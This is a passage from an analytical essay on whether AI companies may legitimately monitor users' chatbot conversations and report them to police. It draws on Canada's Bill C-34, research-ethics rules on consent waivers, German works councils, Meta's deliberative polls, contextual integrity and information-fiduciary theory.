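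*Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an article in the Epoch Times, makes this argument about incentives, citing the bill's large penalties and unclear obligations. The argument is right about mandates in general but less accurate about this one. As drafted, the bill doesn't penalize companies for ignoring a guideline on calling the RCMP. The penalties apply more directly to the crisis protocol, where they would encourage companies to have chatbots interrupt too many conversations. These interruptions are annoying and could discourage a person who wanted to talk, but they don't send police to anyone's home.

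OpenAI also faces dozens of lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge even without a Canadian mandate, so L is already large. A well-written law could lower L by protecting a company that followed the official criteria and decided in good faith not to report. Without such a law, a company's lawyers have to guess how a jury would judge that decision after a shooting, and the safest choice is to report more people.

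### Companies as arms of the police

The US Constitution limits searches by the government, and by private companies only when they act as the government's agents. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied those limits to drug tests by private railways because federal rules required some of the tests and strongly encouraged others. If Congress ordered chatbot companies to scan for threats, defendants would argue that every scan was a government search without a warrant, and courts might exclude the evidence. That risk is a good practical reason for Congress to have left scanning for child sexual abuse images voluntary.

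Even when companies scan voluntarily, privacy groups worry that the police receive the results of searches they could not have carried out themselves, from software that no court has examined. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American research and advocacy group, argued in *United States v. Miller* that the government hadn't shown how Google's matching of abuse images worked or how accurate it was. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2020. EPIC's argument is stronger against a classifier for threats, which has to judge what a person meant and will be wrong far more often.

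### What a statute offers that a policy doesn't

A company can rewrite its policy without asking anyone. OpenAI changed its criteria for calling the police within weeks and announced the new ones in a letter to a minister. The change may well have been right, but users had no vote, no chance to comment and no obvious court in which to challenge it. People can read a proposed law and campaign against it before it passes. Courts can also strike a law down, as the French Constitutional Council did in August 2026 with a ban on social media for children that resembled Canada's.

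The minister's request that OpenAI recheck a year of flagged messages is an even better argument for legislation, because it shows that the state can influence monitoring without a mandate. The request had no legal force, but it was hard for OpenAI to refuse while it faced public anger and the prospect of new laws. If OpenAI complied, a politician's letter would have led its staff to reopen the chats of people the company had already decided not to report. A law could have required the same review while limiting who read the chats and letting a judge hear complaints.

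Two weeks after the shooting, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged ministers to act immediately and bring chatbots under a revised online harms law. They made the case in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. Legislating right after a massacre has a drawback, because lawmakers know who might have been saved by a referral but can't yet identify the people whom needless referrals would harm.

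The case for a statute also assumes that the legislature makes the important decisions. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, complains that C-34 leaves dozens of key issues to future regulations. One member of parliament defended this by claiming that settling them all in the bill would take 1,500 pages. Torys notes that the Commission must publish its draft regulations and let the public comment. That is a real safeguard, but the rules on when to call the police would be guidelines, and the bill's section on guidelines doesn't mention public comment. Elected officials may never vote on the rules that determine whether police visit a ChatGPT user.

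### Users in other countries

A mandate also affects people who had no vote in the country that passed it. Most reports to the American clearinghouse for child abuse material concern users outside the United States. South Korean police learned from the FBI about the South Korean man who threatened Anthropic's headquarters. Companies prefer to run one system for all users, so a threshold written for Canada could easily be applied in Kenya too.

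This matters little for child abuse images, because nearly every country bans them. Countries differ much more about threats and extremism, and some governments would count criticism of themselves as both. A company that has built a channel for reporting users to the Canadian government can no longer tell those governments that it has no way to report users.

A company could apply each mandate only to users in the country that passed it, and refuse mandates that violate human rights. That would protect the Kenyan user from a Canadian rule. It wouldn't help a 15-year-old in Vancouver, whom Bill C-34 aims to protect and who can't vote in Canada either. Whether a law can authorize monitoring people who had no say in it depends on what makes democratic decisions binding.

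## Approval by the public or an independent body

Democracies enforce laws against people who voted the other way, and philosophers disagree about what gives democracies the right to do so. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, takes one of the strictest positions. For Simmons, justifying a state means showing that it is morally acceptable and that people are better off with it than without it. A state is legitimate if it has the right to impose duties on particular people and make them comply. Simmons compares a state to a business, which may be efficient, generous and useful without gaining any right to have you as a customer. A good state likewise has no right to rule a person unless some interaction between them has created that right, which for Locke meant free consent.

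Safety monitoring could be justified without being legitimate in this sense. Suppose careful studies found that OpenAI's monitoring prevented ten killings a year and sent the police to only a handful of harmless people. Those results would be a strong reason to want the monitoring, but they wouldn't settle whether OpenAI may read the messages of someone who never agreed. Similarly, if a retired detective opened his neighbors' mail and caught a blackmailer, they could still question his authority to open it.

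This view still allows some monitoring. Simmons holds that states may not demand anything of unwilling people that one person couldn't demand of another without a state, but individuals may defend each other. If a man tells a bartender that he is going to shoot his manager, the bartender can call the police without the man's permission. A company could do the same if a user told its AI this. Searching for threats, unlike reporting them, needs some special authority, since few people think bartenders may record every table in case a customer says something alarming.

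Immanuel Kant thought that a justified state needs no consent, because people's rights are insecure without a common authority and everyone therefore has a duty to accept one. A company might similarly argue that nobody is safe unless someone monitors chatbots, and that users therefore have to accept monitoring. Simmons objects that Kant never explains how a person who respects everyone's rights injures others by staying outside the state. Even if Kant is right, his argument supports a public authority acting under law, not five companies that each apply their own unpublished threshold.

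A third view, based on equality, comes from the philosopher Thomas Christiano. He argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that democratic decisions bind the losing side because everyone had an equal say, and defying the result would treat fellow citizens as inferiors. This would support a monitoring law's authority, at least over people who could vote. A company can't hold an election, but it could ask an independent board, its users' representatives or a sample of the public to approve its monitoring.

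### Research without consent

Medicine has the most developed rules for acting on people without their individual permission. In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board decides whether researchers may go ahead without consent. The board often belongs to the researchers' own hospital or university, but it must have at least one member from outside.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lets a board waive consent for a low-risk study, such as an analysis of thousands of old patient records, if the board finds and documents that the study meets five conditions.

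| Condition | Does chatbot monitoring meet it? |
|---|---|
| The risk is no more than minimal | Probably for scanning alone, doubtful once it can lead to the police |
| The study isn't practicable without the waiver | Yes for threats, no for quality checks, which could use volunteers' chats |
| Researchers use identifiable data only if the study isn't practicable without it | Often not, since a scan or a first reading doesn't need a name |
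| The waiver won't harm people's rights and welfare | Not for anyone the company wrongly bans or reports |
| People get relevant information afterwards, where appropriate | Mostly not |

Whether monitoring meets the first condition, minimal risk, is less clear than it looks. The regulations define minimal risk by comparison with the risks of daily life. In the invented example of a chatbot with a billion users, careless reviewers reported 1,000 harmless people a year. The average user's yearly risk was therefore one in a million, far below the chance of being hurt in a car. But a crime novelist whose drafts keep setting off the software runs a much higher risk than someone who asks for recipes, and a competent board would want to know about users at higher risk.

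Under the regulations, the board also can't waive consent for storing and reusing someone's identifiable information if that person has refused researchers' request for broad permission to do so. By analogy, a company that gave users a real choice about monitoring couldn't then ask a board to override a refusal.

### Emergency research

Some treatments can only be tested on people who are unable to consent, such as patients whose hearts have stopped. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a "narrow exception" to informed consent for such trials (*Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498*, 1996). The eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* lists the current conditions. Monitoring to help suicidal users comes closer to meeting these conditions than monitoring for threats against others.

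| Condition for an emergency trial | Monitoring for suicide risk | Monitoring for threats to others |
|---|---|---|
| The person's life is in danger, and available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory | For a few users | No, the danger is to someone else |
| The person's medical condition rules out consent | Seldom | No |
| There is no time to ask a legal representative | Sometimes | Not applicable |
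| Nobody can tell in advance who will be eligible | Yes | Yes |
| The person may benefit directly | Yes | Rarely |
| The risks are reasonable for someone in that condition | Unknown without error rates | Unknown without error rates |
| The work isn't practicable without the waiver | Partly, since some users would opt in | Yes |
| Researchers consult the community first | No | No |
| They publish their plans beforehand and the results afterwards | Plans in outline, few results | Plans in outline, few results |
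| An independent committee monitors the data | None that companies have announced | None that companies have announced |
| They tell the person, or the family, as soon as feasible | With Trusted Contact, even before the review | Not promised |

The condition about eligibility is the best match. Doctors can't know whose heart will stop next month, and a company can't know which user will become suicidal or violent. But researchers have no single point at which they could ask all future heart patients for consent, while a company can ask all its chatbot users when they sign up.

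Both kinds of monitoring do worst on consultation, results and oversight, which a company could fix without changing its software. It could appoint an independent committee within a couple of months and give it the error rates in confidence. The FDA's conditions about the person are much harder to satisfy, particularly when monitoring for threats, because they were written for cases where the person who hasn't consented is also the one who stands to benefit.

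A company could object that these rules govern experiments and that monitoring is more like ordinary emergency care. The Code of Federal Regulations leaves doctors free to give such care, and they don't need a board's approval to restart a heart. This is a fair defense of a chatbot that shows a helpline number. It is less convincing for human review and referrals, because doctors in an emergency mostly use treatments that are supported by evidence and meant to benefit the patient. Monitoring a billion people without published figures on its benefits or errors has a good deal in common with an experiment.

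### Whether a community can consent

Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E*, a guide for the university's researchers, explains the emergency exception by saying that "in essence the community 'consents'". The manual itself puts "consents" in quotation marks, and studies of actual consultations suggest that consultation is not real consent.

*Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly thorough consultation before a trial that compared two common sedatives in 2,365 critically ill adults who needed a breathing tube. Staff surveyed 789 patients and relatives in waiting rooms. They also invited more than 200 local groups to meetings, and 156 people came to nine town halls. Another 82 people attended small sessions for those with experience of critical illness. Their comments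 led the researchers to revise documents for patients and change how they trained staff to approach families. Anyone who didn't want to take part in the trial could order a medical bracelet that said so.

In the waiting rooms, 92% either agreed with running the trial without consent or were indifferent to it. Combining the two groups makes support look stronger than it was. The researchers also conclude that they reached over 1.2 million community members, but that figure counts views of their advertisements, and one person can view an advertisement many times. Each site spent about $18,800 and 139 hours of staff time on the work, in addition to what the coordinating center spent. That might be a burden for a hospital but would be negligible for a large AI company.

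People's answers depend heavily on what researchers ask them to approve. *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) collected surveys submitted to the FDA for 27 trials. The surveys had 42,448 respondents in all, though not everyone answered every question.

| What respondents approved | Share |
|---|---|
| Holding the trial in their community | 86.5% |
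| Their own enrollment | 73.0% |
| A family member's enrollment | 68.6% |
| Research without consent in principle | 58.4% |

More people would accept a trial in their community than would join it. The FDA has never specified how much approval is enough, so a board could treat 73% approval as enough support to proceed or as a sign that about a quarter of the patients might object.

The consultations also tended to underrepresent the people most likely to end up in the trials. Men made up 66% of those enrolled but 43% of those surveyed. African Americans made up 29% of the enrolled patients whose race the researchers knew, but about 17% of American survey respondents. Approval was lower in surveys that included more men and more African Americans, so more representative samples would probably have shown lower approval.

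In *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*, Campwala, Guyette and colleagues (2020) interviewed a total of 93 enrolled patients and relatives from the Pittsburgh site of their trial, which had given plasma to badly injured people during helicopter transport. None recalled hearing of the trial through the consultation, and none had known that they could opt out. Some may have forgotten, since the interviews typically took place three and a half years later and nearly half didn't remember the enrollment, but the right to opt out still wasn't protecting many of them.

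About 90% of those interviewed were glad of the enrollment, and 88% accepted that it had happened without consent, although 9% said they would have opted out had they known. Acceptance rose to 95% when the interviewer explained that plasma had saved lives, and fell to 80% when the interviewer asked them to imagine that it had made no difference or done harm. All these figures are probably too favorable, because many of the people the researchers tried to reach had died or declined to talk.

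Users would presumably also judge monitoring by its results. A woman may be grateful that someone read her chat if it led her brother to visit her during a crisis. A family woken by armed officers over a line from a short story won't be grateful. Gratitude afterwards is evidence that the company acted well, but it isn't permission, because the company had to act before anyone knew how things would turn out.

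### A vote for the people being monitored

In many German workplaces, employees elect a works council. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer must get the council's agreement, rather than only consult it, before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. Courts have read "designed to" broadly, so the rule covers technology that could be used this way, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides.

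Unlike a town hall, a works council can refuse monitoring, but in practice it negotiates conditions. For example, it might accept software that logs access to customer files if managers view individual records only after a suspected theft and with a council member present, and if the company deletes all the records after 90 days. The agreement also covers employees who voted for other council candidates, but it doesn't remove their individual rights. The EU's Court of Justice held in *MK v K GmbH* (2024) that such agreements must comply with the GDPR's general rules and that judges can review them fully.

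A council elected by chatbot users could bargain over who reads flagged chats, how much these reviewers see and when they may call the police. But it would have to represent a billion people who have never met, most of whom wouldn't vote. Factory workers, by contrast, know what the cameras in their workplace are like and can complain to their representative in person. Potential victims would also need seats on the council, because users might otherwise bargain for more privacy at the expense of people outside the chat.

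Existing works councils can't approve or reject an AI company's monitoring of employees' chats. In January 2024, one council asked the Hamburg labor court to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT. It lost because the employees used their own accounts in a browser and the employer couldn't see what they wrote. The court accepted that ChatGPT's maker presumably recorded the data, but the council's rights covered only monitoring by the employer.

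### Meta's deliberative poll

A company can more easily consult a few hundred or a few thousand people chosen to resemble the public. In a citizens' assembly, a group of perhaps 100 meets over several weekends and writes recommendations. In a deliberative poll, a larger sample answers a questionnaire, studies balanced briefing materials, talks in small groups, questions experts who disagree with each other, and then answers the questionnaire again. Both methods show what people think after learning about the subject, which ordinary surveys can't.

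AI companies have tried related methods. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for how a chatbot should behave, then trained an experimental model on the result. The exercise did not address who may read users' conversations.

The closest precedent for monitoring comes from virtual reality. Meta's *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) announced a deliberative poll on conduct in closed virtual spaces. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which ran the poll, reports that more than 6,300 social media users from 32 countries took part over a weekend in December 2022. They discussed 56 proposals in 23 languages, while a control group of similar size answered the questionnaires without deliberating.

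The participants had to weigh the privacy of people who had chosen to meet in a members-only space against the safety of anyone bullied there. The share who agreed that platform owners should have access to video from these spaces rose from 59% before the discussions to 71% afterwards. Support for requiring the creators of spaces with repeated bullying to take a course on moderation rose from 67% to 78%. Harsher measures had less support, and only 43% wanted to remove such spaces.

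Chatbot users might not become more supportive of monitoring after a weekend of deliberation, because a chatbot conversation involves only one person. In a virtual room, the victim of harassment is present, and a recording may be the only proof of what happened. A panel on chatbots would also need to see the companies' unpublished error rates and thresholds for contacting the police.

After the weekend, 79% of participants were confident that Meta would take the results seriously. Meta says that the forum "played a direct role" in its decision to add mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech in public worlds. Public worlds were the easier case because participants worried less about privacy there, and Meta's account mentions no decision about video in members-only spaces. Meta's *What happens when you report someone in a members-only world in Worlds* explains that Meta now hides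 a members-only world if its creator leaves a report unresolved for 14 days. This policy resembles one that 63% of participants favored, making badly run spaces less visible, but it is unclear whether the forum influenced it.

Meta has held three more forums since then, all on generative AI, with 1,545 people in 2023, 887 in 2024 and 503 in November 2025. The guiding questions it lists cover the principles AI should follow and how people want to use AI agents, but not staff reading chats or calling the police. Meta chooses the topics and decides what to do with the answers, so participants can inform its policy but can't authorize it the way a works council can.

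### The norms of the setting

Helen Nissenbaum, one of the scholars who described the transparency paradox, would start with the conversation itself rather than a vote. Her paper *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) argues that information always moves within some social setting, such as medicine, friendship or work, and that each setting has norms about who may pass what to whom. On her view, privacy means following those norms. For example, a doctor can know about a patient's depression without violating his privacy, but telling the patient's employer would violate it.

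As Tran and colleagues summarize the theory, a flow of information has five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as "in confidence". A change in any of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. If a man complains to a chatbot about his manager, and the complaint goes to a reviewer and then to a police officer, the words stay the same but the recipient and the terms change each time.

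The theory is hard to apply here because judging those changes requires knowing which setting a chatbot belongs to. The Florida sheriff compared the woman's use of Claude to a diary, which nobody else should read. People expect a search engine to do some logging, and they expect a therapist to keep confidences except when there is serious danger. One user may treat a chatbot as all three in an afternoon, and the technology is too new to have firm norms of its own.

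Nissenbaum allows a new practice to depart from existing norms if it serves the purposes of the setting better, so a check for suicidal intent might be acceptable in a conversation about health. Having a contractor read the same conversation to grade the prose would be harder to defend. This test usefully separates kinds of monitoring that a privacy policy lumps together. But people's expectations partly follow what companies do, so ten years of routine monitoring could create the norm used to excuse it. The test also fits awkwardly with Tran and colleagues' experiment, in which the recipient made no detectable difference to how appropriate people found the sharing of their chats.

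### Companies as fiduciaries

The law treats doctors and lawyers as fiduciaries, meaning that they must act in the interests of the people who have to confide in them, whatever those people have signed. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies owe their users similar duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. He argues that because users depend on these companies and can't check what they do with the data, the companies shouldn't be free to use it against them.

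The idea suits chatbots better than it suited the social networks Balkin was writing about, since people ask chatbots for advice they would otherwise seek from a doctor or lawyer. It is also popular. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans want AI safeguards by a 9 to 1 margin*, 90% of Americans agree that AI companies should have a legal duty of loyalty to their users.

Loyalty needn't rule out every referral. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) involved a patient who told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and then killed her. California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an intended victim. A fiduciary can therefore warn others about a serious danger, but can't search a patient's file for anything that might interest the police, or report a doubtful case mainly to avoid being sued.

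Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). The directors of most large American companies already owe duties to shareholders under Delaware law, and Khan and Pozen doubt that these directors can be loyal to users whose interests conflict with the shareholders'. They also think the comparison with doctors makes companies that profit from getting people to reveal more and stay longer look better than they are. Their deeper worry is that a vague new duty would distract lawmakers from stronger remedies, such as limits on the companies' business model or size. Balkin replied that companies already have to obey many laws that cost their shareholders money, and that this duty could be another.

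Balkin's argument about shareholders is stronger than Khan and Pozen's, because a statute could put the duty to users first. Their doubts about vagueness are more serious for monitoring, because a duty of loyalty wouldn't tell a reviewer how sure to be before calling the police on the man who is angry with his manager. Even two conscientious therapists who had met him might disagree about him, and the reviewer wouldn't have met him.

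### What the public says it wants

The Tumbler Ridge shooting prompted the most relevant surveys, which were of Canadians. In March 2026 the Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026) reported on a poll of 4,005 adults. The poll asked whether, when someone "is using [an AI chatbot] to discuss illegal, or potentially illegal, topics", companies like OpenAI should "be legally required to report this to Canadian authorities or not".

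| Answer offered | Share |
|---|---|
| "Yes, even if it's potentially illegal" | 32% |
| "Yes, if it's illegal" | 45% |
| "No, not at all" or "Not sure/ Can't say" | About 23% |

Three-quarters of Canadians thus favored some duty to report, but it is hard to tell what duty they had in mind. Discussing an illegal topic is usually legal, and the first answer, taken literally, would require companies to report a great many people who ask chatbots about drug laws, tax evasion or the plots of murder mysteries. The second answer, which was the most popular, might not have required a report in the case that prompted the question, because describing scenarios of gun violence to a chatbot may not be a crime. The question also omitted that finding chats to report requires scanning everyone's, and that most of the people reported could be harmless.

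The Logic (2026) reported in April that 77% of respondents to its subscriber survey would require chatbot companies to report suspected imminent violence. Nearly all of them also had reservations about trusting those companies to safeguard their privacy. These views are consistent, because a person can want a company to call the police in an emergency without wanting its staff to search through chats for one. However, subscribers to a business news site aren't typical Canadians.

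*Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, argues that public concern about chatbots provides "democratic legitimacy for mandatory intervention". In a February survey of 1,454 people, more than 70% were concerned about every major risk it asked about. This is good evidence that the public would support a government that regulated chatbots. But 79% were worried about violations of privacy, so the same concern could justify more monitoring or less. If such a law has democratic authority, that authority comes from the vote in Parliament, where legislators have to choose between more and less monitoring and are accountable for their choice.

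### Why a majority can't consent for everyone

If a perfect survey found that 77% of ChatGPT's users, when fully informed, wanted OpenAI to monitor chats and report threats, OpenAI would have good reason to think its policy was reasonable. But it wouldn't have the consent of the other 23%, because the majority can't consent on their behalf.

Even the 77% may not have consented, because people who support a policy are often thinking about others, in this case dangerous people, and don't expect it to affect them. The emergency trials show the same gap between accepting research in the neighborhood and agreeing to take part in it. The company would have to ask each supporter for consent to monitor their own chats.

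Simmons also objects to treating approval as a source of authority for another reason. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call a government legitimate if its people believe that it is. Simmons points out that, by that definition, a state could make itself legitimate by indoctrinating its people. AI companies are far from doing this, but a company whose chatbot a billion people talk to every month has an unusual opportunity to influence what they regard as normal.

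Song argues in *Legitimacy as Affirmation* that citizens who affirm their state in effect license it to use its power against them, even though affirming isn't the same as consenting. Applied to chatbots, this could explain why a user who warmly approves of monitoring has little to complain about when a reviewer opens her chat. It doesn't justify monitoring a user who has never approved of it.

Disapproval is also more common in some groups than in others. Surveys about the emergency trials found less support when more of the respondents came from the groups that researchers enrolled most often. Users who write about violence for a living, or who have reason to fear a police visit, would similarly suffer more than their share of monitoring mistakes, and they would be outvoted in almost any poll.
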